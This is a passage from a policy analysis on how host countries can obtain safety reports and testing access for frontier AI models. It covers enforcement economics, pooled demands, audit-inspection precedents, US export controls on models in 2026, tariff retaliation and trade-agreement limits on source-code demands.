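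The college would also keep a common file on each model. The joint exercises suggest what it should contain.

| Entry in the file | Problem it would help to prevent |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and state of its safeguards | Members compare results from different products |
| Settings, attempts allowed and limits on length | A difference in set-up looks like a difference in the model |
| Prompts and tools used for elicitation | A weak attempt passes for evidence of safety |
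| Scoring rules and who or what judged the answers | A lenient judge hides harmful answers |
| Known faults in the tests | Members mistake a broken task for a model's failure |
| Evidence withheld, and by whom | Readers take an incomplete file for a full one |
| Incidents and repairs | A member learns of a problem only after it spreads |

The most hazardous test material could stay with the institute that produced it, with only a note of its existence in the file.

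Under a crisis procedure, each member would name an officer on duty at all hours, and the first government to learn of an incident would tell the affected country that day. The college could also agree on when a halted agent may run again. Under the American guidance that ExecutiveGov describes, developers are already asked to confirm containment before agents resume work. Members should rehearse the procedure, since contact details go out of date quickly.

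### Whether enforcement would end voluntary access

Developers might stop giving institutes access to their models if the testers could punish them. On this view, an institute's lack of enforcement powers is useful because engineers can discuss an embarrassing result without worrying that it will become evidence against the company, and a developer can hand over a model months before any law requires it. There is some evidence for this. The UK institute has tested models before release without any power to demand them, while no evaluation under the AI Office's powers had been announced by the end of 2026.

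Having no enforcement powers did not protect the UK from losing visibility into Mythos 5.1. Although CAISI's role is voluntary, the US government can still restrict a developer's model through other agencies. Developers cooperate with CAISI anyway, perhaps because refusing would look worse. Sexton objects that a company can leave a voluntary system at any time and has most reason to do so when it expects a bad result.

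Bank supervision shows that cooperation and legal power can coexist. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues that a supervisor's discretion encourages companies to be open, because those that cooperate can expect lighter treatment. The supervisor can begin with informal advice and escalate only if this fails. Wills accepts that officials might use their discretion arbitrarily or become too deferential to companies that can offer them much higher salaries. The argument also fits a home country better than a host, because a developer can avoid a demanding host's supervision by staying out of its market.

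A host could instead keep testing and enforcement in separate bodies and require the testers to report only the most serious risks to the enforcer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would do this with licensed private auditors. According to Sexton, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. A national AI institute could follow a similar rule, reporting the gravest findings to a regulator and sharing ordinary weaknesses only with the developer.

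Some developers would still refuse to take part, so a host that depends heavily on frontier models should eventually require developers by law to give access for testing. Until it has staff who can use that access, it has more to gain from testing alongside an institute that already has such staff.

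## When the threat of losing a market changes a developer's conduct

A legal duty to hand over a model or a report works only if developers would rather obey than refuse or leave the market. Their choice depends on how much the market is worth to them, how burdensome the duty is, and whether they believe the host jurisdiction will enforce it.

### What a developer loses by refusing

A developer that considers only money will comply when:

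cost of compliance < chance of enforcement × (local profit lost + fine).

The local profit lost is the profit a developer would give up if the host country shut it out. This can be less than the profit recorded in its accounts for that country, because a developer short of chips could sell the same computing power to customers elsewhere.

The figures below are invented and cover one year.

| | Large market | Small market |
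|---|---|---|
| Local profit | €900 million | €20 million |
| Fine | €600 million | €10 million |
| Chance of enforcement | 30 percent | 10 percent |
| Expected loss from refusing | 0.3 × (900 + 600) = €450 million | 0.1 × (20 + 10) = €3 million |

Suppose each government wants a model report written to its own specification, and each report costs the developer €8 million. The developer complies in the large market but not in the small one. The small host could instead ask for a copy of the report the developer has already written for the large market, with a short local annex. If this cost €1 million, the developer would comply. The main economic argument for mirror filing is that a small host may be able to get existing evidence from a developer even when it can't make the developer produce new evidence.

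The small host could also make enforcement more likely, perhaps by hiring staff and penalising one company that ignored it. If the chance rose from 10 to 40 percent, the expected loss would be:

0.4 × (20 + 10) = €12 million.

The developer would then write the €8 million report, although the fine is no larger than before.

Larger fines can push a developer to comply, but they can't make it spend more on compliance than the market is worth to it, because it can leave. Leaving the small market costs the developer €20 million a year, whatever the fine. With a fine of €500 million and a 10 percent chance of enforcement, staying and refusing to comply would cost an expected €52 million. The developer would therefore comply if the duty cost €8 million, but leave if it cost €30 million.

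The threat of losing the Italian market changed OpenAI's conduct but not DeepSeek's. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added an age check for Italian users and a form with which Europeans could object to the use of their data in training. DeepSeek rejected the same authority's jurisdiction in 2025 and lost its place in the Italian app stores. OpenAI had more to lose than DeepSeek, whose app was free, because it sold subscriptions in Italy and had reason to fear that other European authorities would follow the Italian one.

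The rule leaves out precedent and reputation. A developer may refuse a demand that costs little to meet because it fears that many other governments will copy it. It may also accept an expensive demand because a public refusal would worry its business customers.

### What the host loses

Shutting out a model also hurts the country that does it. Suppose that people and businesses in the small market get €200 million a year more value from this model than from the next best one. The host would then give up €200 million to deprive the developer of €20 million. The developer can make the same calculation and will conclude that enforcement is unlikely.

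If a rival's model is almost as good, the host might lose only €10 million by shutting a developer out of its market, which makes its threat to do so much easier to believe. Hosts therefore have the most leverage over developers whose models have close competitors, and the least over those whose models have unique abilities, even though these are the models hosts most need to know about.

A smaller threat can work better. Suppose that €6 million of the developer's local profit comes from government contracts, and that the host is 70 percent likely to cancel them if the developer refuses to report. The expected loss is:

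0.7 × 6 = €4.2 million.

This is more than the €3 million in the table, even though the host is threatening less than a third of the profit. Ministers can switch suppliers without taking a popular product away from voters.

A ban may also fail to stop people from using the model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves demand to unapproved tools and offshore providers, where officials see less. He writes mainly about models with published weights, but he cites a 2025 Gartner survey that applies more widely. Of the 302 cybersecurity leaders surveyed, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees in their organisations were using prohibited public AI tools. A national ban might be harder to evade than an office rule. Still, a host that banned a model to get more information about it could end up with less,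 while the developer kept some customers through foreign accounts.

### The Brussels effect

A host can benefit from a larger market's threats without making any of its own. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* traces this idea largely to the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Under the Brussels effect, the EU sets a demanding standard for its own market, and companies follow it elsewhere because one standard is cheaper or simpler than two. Other governments may also copy the EU's law, but the effect on companies does not depend on that.

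The threat of losing the EU market changes a developer's conduct only if the EU can enforce its rules and the market is too valuable to abandon. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, include strict rules, regulatory capacity and inelastic demand among the conditions for EU rules to influence companies abroad. Demand is inelastic when customers keep buying even if the rules make a product more expensive or less convenient.

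A company that has decided to stay then compares two costs. It applies the EU's standard worldwide if:

extra cost of using the standard elsewhere < cost of running two versions.

If applying the standard outside Europe would cost a developer €15 million a year and a second version would cost €40 million, the developer will use one version everywhere. If the second version cost only €2 million, only Europeans would get the stricter version.

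The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) predicted that large American companies would stay in the EU and generally comply with the AI Act, even in their American operations. They have stayed so far, and most of the leading American developers have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. Whether they also follow EU rules in other countries depends on how easily they can limit their compliance to the EU.

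### Whether a developer can split its compliance by market

Whether the threat of losing a market changes a developer's conduct depends on the product. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* contrasts connected platforms such as LinkedIn, which are hard to run under separate rules in each market, with systems that a company builds for local use. A frontier model has features of both, because the developer trains one model for the world but can attach different documents, filters and terms of use in each country.

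Schwab and colleagues report two opposing views of what this means for the AI Act. In one, Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues that AI compliance is easier to split by market than data protection compliance was. To meet the EU's data protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that stored personal data and recorded consent, and afterwards had little reason to keep a weaker system for other customers. With AI, the expensive part is the model, which can stay the same everywhere. A developer can give Europeans full documentation and other countries only the minimum their laws require.

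Iradukunda had taken the opposite view some months before Christoph, in an October 2025 article for the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Nairobi. Iradukunda argued that signatories will treat the EU's Code as their global baseline, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market would cost too much.

| | Prediction for reports | Prediction for safeguards |
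|---|---|---|
| Christoph | The EU gets full reports; other countries get what their own laws demand | EU rules could change frontier models worldwide, but only if the EU specifies them early enough |
| Iradukunda | The developer does the same tests for every market, but other governments have no automatic right to the results | People everywhere get a model that meets the Code |

Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they seem to, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models whose safeguards require changes to the model. Iradukunda's argument is strong where a safeguard is part of the model or of the developer's own operations. If a developer removes instructions for making pathogens from the training data, the model lacks them in Nairobi as well as in Paris. Protecting the weights better against theft also helps everyone.

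However, many safeguards are separate from the model. A developer can use other software to block dangerous requests, check who its customers are or watch for suspicious accounts, and can apply these measures only to some users. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer selected organisations versions with fewer restrictions than the public gets. They could also vary restrictions by country, but an attacker might then connect through the country with the weakest filters, which gives developers a reason of their own to keep the main filters the same everywhere.

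Christoph is more persuasive about reports. Sending a document to Brussels doesn't give officials in Canberra or Nairobi access to it, and a developer avoids extra work and protects its secrets by not sending it to them. Countries outside the EU may therefore get many of the Code's safeguards without asking, but still have to ask for evidence that the safeguards work.

Regulators will find it easier to ask developers for a report if the same report can serve several of them. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, imagines a compliance team choosing between a package for Europe alone and one that other regulators can also use. He wants each model report to include a standard summary of the evaluation that gives the model version, the evaluators' access, the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities, the statistical tests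 and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether the evaluation met its own threshold. If the AI Office accepts reports in any form, he expects every country to design its own template and developers to prepare five packages instead of one.

Christoph does not want every evaluator to use the same method, since different methods can reveal different risks. He also expects some countries to prefer their own system even if it costs more, because they want to build up local testers. Where official guidance is vague, companies write their own interim packages. Schwab and colleagues report Christoph's warning that these packages become separate national systems that are costly to merge later.

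### How often developers have held models back

If strict rules drive developers away, developers should release models later, or not at all, where rules are strict. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI compared the EU and UK with the United States and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release. The study has not been formally peer-reviewed.

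Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. GovAI lists 68 cases, which is roughly what these percentages give if a model held back in both places counts twice:

(0.11 × 375) + (0.07 × 375) ≈ 67.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases, or 82 percent, mainly to regulation. It attributes nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or a product that was not ready. The remaining three have no stated main cause.

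Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models. The UK has broadly similar data protection law but had fewer delays. GovAI suggests this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to say how it applied to language models. A company deciding whether to release a model considers both how likely enforcement is and how well it can predict what the regulator wants.

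The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model at the time. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The EU waited 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app while that model ranked first, but European software companies could use it through its API as soon as American ones could.

Meta held back the most, delaying or withholding about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. This fits the decision rule, because Meta gave away the weights of many of its models in this period and so lost little direct revenue by keeping one out of Europe.

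Delays became less common over time. GovAI found no case of the four companies delaying or withholding a publicly released model in the EU or UK during the first five months of 2026. It suggests this was because the companies had built up their compliance teams and had more to gain from selling widely, and because regulators had made the rules clearer. The finding does not cover models that developers offered only to selected organisations, such as Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber. GovAI thinks American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is.

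The GovAI study is weak evidence on reporting duties. It found no strong sign that the AI Act had delayed any release, but the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Data protection law can also demand much more than a report, because it may call into question the data a company has already used to train its model. A developer that held back a model for that reason might still be willing to send a host some documents. The reasons for delays are also uncertain, since a company may prefer to publicly blame a regulator when its product is late.

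### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit firms

The clearest case of inspectors gaining access to closed records through a market threat comes from accounting. Since 2002, American law has required any firm that audits a company listed in the United States to accept inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. China refused to let the inspectors see audit papers on its territory, citing sovereignty and state secrets. A cooperation agreement in 2013 changed little. Chinese companies kept selling shares in New York because the law set no firm deadline for them to stop.

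In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had invented roughly $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission to ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could not fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row.

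The Board formally declared in December 2021 that it could not inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. During 2022 the Commission publicly named more than a hundred companies at risk of delisting. In April, China's securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that its own officials must lead on-site inspections, and in August the two sides signed an agreement. More than 30 of the Board's staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. On 15 December, before any company had been delisted under the Act, the Board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time.

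The inspections were worth having. The Board examined eight audits by two firms and found serious deficiencies in seven of them.

The order of events suggests that the threat worked, particularly as the duty to accept inspections had existed for almost twenty years without a deadline. But China's economy was struggling in 2022, and its leaders had other reasons to reassure foreign investors, so the timing isn't proof. Five large state-owned companies also chose to give up their New York listings, which they announced in August 2022, two weeks before the agreement.

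| What helped in the audit case | Whether it holds for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| More than 200 Chinese companies, together worth over $1 trillion, had listings in the United States | The EU may be as hard for a developer to replace; few other hosts are |
| Inspectors could say plainly whether they had full access | A regulator can say whether a report arrived, but not so easily whether the tests in it were good |
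| The statute fixed a deadline and left officials little choice about the penalty | The Commission decides at each step whether to act against a model |
| Many American investors could sell their shares or exchange them for shares in Hong Kong | Users can switch only if another model is nearly as good |
| The Board had inspectors ready to go | Most hosts have few people who could check a developer's evidence |

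One advantage of AI over the audit case is that a developer can usually send its own report abroad, unless national security or export law forbids it. The Chinese auditors could not open their files until their government allowed it.

A host could copy the fixed deadline. Its law might automatically end government contracts for a model if the developer has not supplied the model report within 30 days of release. Congress gave China three years, which left plenty of time to negotiate. An AI model may be out of date within one year, so the host would have to set a much shorter period and be ready to act at the end of it.

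### Pooling several small markets

Small hosts can improve their position by asking for the same thing. Take ten countries like the small market in the first table. If each wants its own €8 million report, the developer faces a bill of €80 million and an expected loss of only €30 million, so it refuses them all. Suppose that the ten agree on one common report for €8 million, with a local annex for each country at €0.5 million:

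8 + (10 × 0.5) = €13 million.

This is well below €30 million, so the developer complies. The group does not even need all ten. With *n* members, the developer complies when:

3*n* > 8 + 0.5*n*.

This holds when *n* is more than 3.2, so four countries are enough. Most of the gain comes from sharing the cost of the report, and the members don't have to be any tougher than they were alone.

Groups like this tend to break up. A developer could offer one member early access to its next model, or a new data centre, in return for dropping the demand. Each member would also prefer to leave enforcement to the others, since a country that shuts out a model bears the loss alone while all the members get the report. The members could reduce this problem by writing the penalty into their own laws in advance, so that a joint finding against a developer took effect in every member country at once.

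Schwab and colleagues point to Japan's government procurement guideline of June 2026, which sets out the evidence a generative AI supplier should provide, wherever it built the model. Several governments could adopt the same list. Schwab and colleagues also cite the consultant Cyrus Hodes, who argues that developers' incentives change when several sizeable economies align their requirements.

A country with no leverage over a developer might be able to use another regulator's. Iradukunda suggests that governments could record serious incidents under the same categories of harm as the EU's Code and share the records with the AI Office, which can demand answers from the developer. Kenya, for example, could report a failure that first appeared in Swahili. Iradukunda warns that the better-resourced partner in such partnerships tends to set the agenda and the methods. The AI Office would also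 have to be willing to spend its limited staff time on harm outside Europe.

### Certifying countries

A more ambitious plan would put pressure on home governments as well as developers. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. It would set minimum standards for national regulation of civilian AI and check whether each country enforces them. National regulators would still deal with the companies, so a country with frontier developers would not have to open those developers' secrets to international inspectors.

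Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to such countries. The organisation could make enforcing both bans a condition of certification, so a member that failed to do so would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem of collective enforcement, since members would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules.

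Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, expect that a few founding states could start the regime by agreeing on standards, and that these states' trade rules would give others a reason to join. The international organisation they propose could also monitor companies as a service to poorer countries.

Aviation shows how certifying a country can work. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international safety standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, which meant that Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. The penalty was mild enough for the United States to impose on a neighbour, but it still did enough harm that Mexico wanted it lifted. Mexico changed its aviation law and recovered its rating in September 2023.

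The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose is much harsher. The United States has no federal law that supervises frontier developers, so it would probably fail certification today. Members would then have to refuse American software that uses American models, and perhaps cars or medicines designed with those models. Customs officers could not tell by inspecting a car whether AI helped design it. The founding members would suffer the most, because they would give up these goods before enough countries had joined to put real pressure on the US government.

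A milder version would suit reporting better. Members could follow the Mexican example and let existing services continue, but withhold new government contracts from developers in uncertified countries. They could also certify any developer that voluntarily met the standard, so that a company willing to report would not suffer for its government's inaction.

### Leicht's case against using market leverage

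Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks most of this effort is a mistake. *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (Leicht, 2026) argues that countries without frontier developers have little leverage over how the United States and China develop AI. Leicht agrees with Iradukunda that developers can't feasibly build wholly separate products for each market. He thinks this makes matters worse, because a rule on market entry then becomes an attempt to control development in another country, and the American government will treat it as one.

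Leicht argues that consumer markets gave the EU influence over foreign technology companies while few politicians were paying attention. Officials could settle the details quietly, and companies adapted before opposition formed. AI is now a central political issue, so a developer that finds a rule too burdensome can quickly ask Washington for help. He accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's Code is an effective way to apply the AI Act, but doubts that Europe could enforce it once it became burdensome.

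Leicht also objects that a country which uses its limited influence to make frontier AI safer for the world has less left for its own needs. He would rather governments prepare for criminal misuse, invest in defensive technology and protect their economies. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) make the related argument that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht proposed that allied democracies spend about $500 billion over four years building frontier models together. If they succeeded, they would become home countries themselves.

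Some critics think these countries are stronger than Leicht allows. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they could withhold chips from the United States or turn to China if Washington denied them access to frontier AI. Leicht agrees that countries important to the chip supply chain have real leverage, but he calls using it "economically suicidal". As with a market ban, a threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would ruin the country that made it. It might be credible if a government thought its survival was at stake, but not if a developer was merely late in publishing a report on a model.

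Leicht's argument is strongest against demands that would change how a developer trains its models or delay their release. Complying would burden the developer heavily, so the host needs to have a large market and be willing to carry out its threat. The EU has a large market, but by the end of 2026 it had not announced a fine or a restriction on any model, so nobody knows whether it would carry out a threat.

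Leicht's argument is weaker against requests for information. Sharing a copy of an existing report takes a developer little effort, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's questions and told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches. Leicht doubts that the EU's transparency rules add enough to California's to justify the effort, but the Code calls for the evidence behind test results, which California's law does not.

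A government that followed Leicht's advice would need the same information. To protect its hospitals and banks from criminals who use AI, it has to know which attacks the newest models can carry out and how easily someone can get around their safeguards. If it asked for the report on those grounds, it would be using its influence to defend itself, as Leicht recommends.

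## How home governments and trade law limit what hosts can demand

A developer willing to share its safety reports may not be free to do so. Its home government can block other countries' access to the model, keep information about it secret, or retaliate against a host country for its rules. In 2026 the United States suspended foreign access to two models, reviewed others under rules it would not publish, and threatened allies with tariffs over their digital laws.

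### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that the letter required a licence to send either model to any other country or release it to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic's own foreign employees therefore lost access too.

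Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The department sometimes uses letters like this to tell one company that a product needs a licence, and had sent them to Nvidia about chips bound for China. According to Mondaq, the department had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

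The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had watched a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government had described its evidence to the company only orally.

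On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted users. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The decision applied only to these two models, so the department could impose similar controls on another model from any American developer.

It may not need to. That same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, then released it widely on 9 July. Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, quotes a White House official who insisted that "no such permission is required or granted".

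### What the suspension did to hosts' leverage

Making market access depend on reporting gives a host leverage only if the developer is free to sell there. For 18 days, Anthropic could not sell Fable 5 in host countries, so a host's threat to block the model unless it received a safety report would have had no force.

A developer must also weigh the host's penalties against the home country's. The EU can fine a developer, but a person who wilfully breaks American export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years. The licence requirement covered all foreign persons, which would include officials of the EU's AI Office. If the Commission had demanded access to test Fable 5 that month, Anthropic would have needed the US government's permission to grant it.

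British users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, even though Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute among the organisations that tested the model's safeguards before launch. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the directive and said that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly hurt its business. Canada's AI laws could not have helped Legion, because the directive bound Anthropic in the United States.

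The United States could sustain the next suspension more easily if developers can identify foreign users and cut off only them. The June order inconvenienced American customers as much as foreign ones, which probably added to the pressure to end it. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends that developers and their customers consider whether they need to check for these.

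Switching to Chinese models may not solve the problem. Hogue-Spears reports that China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer of 2026 to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models. A host can keep using open weights it has already downloaded even if the developer's government restricts access, but it would get no updates or technical support.

Hogue-Spears advises companies to keep a second supplier ready and to test switching to it in advance. A host government could require its banks and hospitals to do this, which would also make the government's threats to block a model more believable.

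### The unpublished review under Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter, President Trump signed an order that set up a less demanding procedure. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, then uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence.

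Many accounts describe the 30 days as a period before public release. In the order's text, they come before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days with its partners before its wide release. If the government used its full period and the partners then had a model for as long as that, a host outside the group would first see it:

30 + 13 = 43 days after the US government did.

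Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline. The export controls gave developers a strong reason to participate. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suspects that developers expect resistance to harm them more than cooperation would.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the review framework, and the White House then decided to keep it secret. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations had early access by then, with no published criteria for choosing them. Officials had also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. A host can't rely on the American review in place of its own because it doesn't know which models the government has reviewed, what the reviewers looked for or what they found.

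Some of this secrecy is unnecessary. De Mooy accepts that certain technical findings must stay classified, but points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The government could publish the kinds of cyber capability that make a model "covered", along with the length and outcome of each review, so that hosts would at least know which models had concerned US officials.

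The order also mentions nondisclosure requirements. These are most naturally read as protecting a developer's secrets while the government holds them, so they should not stop the developer from sending its own test results abroad. The order lets officials share NSA assessments with developers, but a company that passed classified findings to a foreign government without permission could face prosecution.

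### A test result that the home government wants kept secret

Suppose an American developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and run 50 cyber tests on a new model. In six of them, the model found working attacks on control software that power stations use in both America and Europe. The other 44 produced nothing sensitive. The AI Office wants the full results, and American officials object.

The Code accepts redactions only where national security law requires them, so much depends on the form of the government's objection. A licence requirement or a formal classification could meet that test. A developer that redacted its report only because an official asked it to, for example in a phone call from the White House, would be breaking the Code.

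Export law may apply even when the model itself needs no licence. Homeland Security Newswire cites its authors' earlier research, which found that a model's output can sometimes count as controlled technical data and that a cyber or biological evaluation could release such data to whoever runs it. The six transcripts might therefore need a licence even though anyone in Europe can buy access to the model.

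| Option | What the AI Office would learn | Whose agreement it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted report | 44 results in full; for the other six, the type of target and whether the attack worked | The developer's, and perhaps the US government's | It cannot check the six results that matter most |
| Transfer between governments | Possibly all 50 results | The US government's | The Americans may refuse or limit how it uses them |
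| Its own test | Whatever its testers can get the model to do | Nobody's for ordinary paid access; the developer's for a version without safeguards | If the testers fail, the model may still be dangerous |
| Refusing the model access to the market | Nothing | Nobody's outside the EU | Attackers can still use the model from elsewhere |

The redacted report is the quickest option and should come first. It needs to state that six results are missing and give the legal reason for each, so that the AI Office knows what to pursue.

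A transfer between governments could fill the gap. The EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007, but it doesn't oblige either side to share anything. Such agreements also normally forbid the recipient to use the information for a new purpose without the sender's consent, so the Commission might learn that a model is dangerous but be unable to cite the evidence in a decision to restrict it.

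That restriction would not apply to evidence from the AI Office's own tests. If its testers got the model to attack similar software with the safeguards on, that would prove an ordinary customer could do the same. A failed attempt would show little, because the American testers may have used better tools or a version with fewer safeguards.

Refusing market access would punish the developer but leave the power stations exposed. Europe most urgently needs a software repair, which the manufacturer can send to all its customers without revealing how the model found the flaw. Executive Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs between American agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The order gives foreign governments no role in the clearinghouse, so a host should ask for a contact there in advance.

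### Tariffs as a response to digital rules

Even if a host's demand raises no security problem, the United States may treat it as an unfair burden on American companies. Its main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it investigate another country's practices and respond with tariffs or other restrictions. Section 301 became more important after the Supreme Court struck down Trump's broadest tariffs in February 2026. A practice can count as "unreasonable" under Section 301, and so lead to tariffs, even if it breaks no trade agreement.

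The United States increased its pressure on foreign digital rules over the course of a year. In Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025), US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained that the EU was neglecting its promise to treat American digital companies fairly, days after the EU had fined the social network X €120 million. A week later his office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists Mistral AI among the companies his office named. The office also warned other countries against adopting "an EU-style strategy", according to Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025). The Korea Times (2026) reports that in April Greer told Congress he hoped for "outcomes" from Korea, Australia and the EU.

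In July 2026 the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest online platforms. The next day Trump announced an investigation of the EU's trade practices and predicted that such penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026). Penfrat (2026) quotes an October Politico article, according to which the US would not lower its tariffs on European steel and other goods unless the EU enforced the Act less strictly.

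In late November Greer's office was still preparing investigations of digital rules in the EU, Korea and Australia, according to a Politico report cited in SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*. This suggests Trump's July announcement had not yet led to a formal case.

A separate set of tariffs could serve the same purpose. On 25 November the office proposed new duties on 14 economies for producing too many manufactured goods. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* puts the main rate at up to 15 percent for both the EU and Korea, rising to 20 percent for the EU and 25 percent for Korea if the United States is dissatisfied with consultations or existing commitments. Korea promised in 2025 that its laws on digital services would not discriminate against American companies. If Washington counts that promise as one of those commitments, a dispute about software could raise the duty on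 Korean cars.

The sums are large compared with any fine on a developer. The EU sells the United States roughly €500 billion of goods a year. If trade stayed the same and no products were exempt, a rise from 15 to 20 percent would add:

0.05 × €500 billion = €25 billion a year in duties.

American importers would pay the duties, but European exporters would lose sales or have to cut their prices. By comparison, the largest AI Act fine on a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. The EU's trade officials might therefore object to a fine that its AI officials consider justified.

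These disputes are mainly about online platforms, digital taxes and network fees. None of the reported investigations names a duty to report on AI models, but the same reasoning could easily extend to one. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that a country may respond when a partner's rules fall disproportionately on its leading companies. Since most frontier developers are American, any duty on frontier models will fall disproportionately on American companies, even if the host wrote it without regard to nationality.

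Threats can also become less effective when they are repeated. Chapman's *'Tide is turning'* summarises a Politico report that many European governments had become less afraid of a clash after the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections. One diplomat asked, "what do we have to lose?" But Ireland and Malta still opposed the proposed digital tax, and the EU needs broad agreement among its 27 countries to withstand a long trade dispute.

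### What trade agreements say about source code

Some trade agreements limit a host's demands directly. Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, bars each country from requiring access to the source code of another member's software as a condition of importing, selling or using it. The ban also covers an "algorithm expressed in that source code". Under the agreement, an algorithm is a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result.

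The second paragraph makes an exception for regulators and courts. They may require a company to preserve its code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. Canada could therefore demand code from a developer after an incident, but it would struggle to justify collecting code from every developer before sale.

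The table applies the article to demands that Canada might make of an American developer. No published ruling has applied the article to a frontier model, so the table's answers are based on the article's wording.

| Demand | Does Article 19.16 forbid it? |
|---|---|
| A report of test results, or notice of an incident | No, since neither contains source code |
| Access to the running model for testing | No, since the testers see only its answers |
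| A detailed account of training methods | Possibly, if it reveals an algorithm in the code |
| A copy of the model's weights | Unclear |
| Training code from every developer before sale | Yes, unless each review counts as a specific examination |
| Training code for an investigation of one incident | No, if the regulator keeps it confidential |

Weights are hard to classify because the agreement doesn't define source code. People don't write weights as instructions and can't read them as a program, so Canada could argue that they are data. The developer could reply that the weights and the code together determine the steps the model takes to reach an answer. A host rarely needs its own copy of the weights and can avoid the argument by testing the model on the developer's servers.

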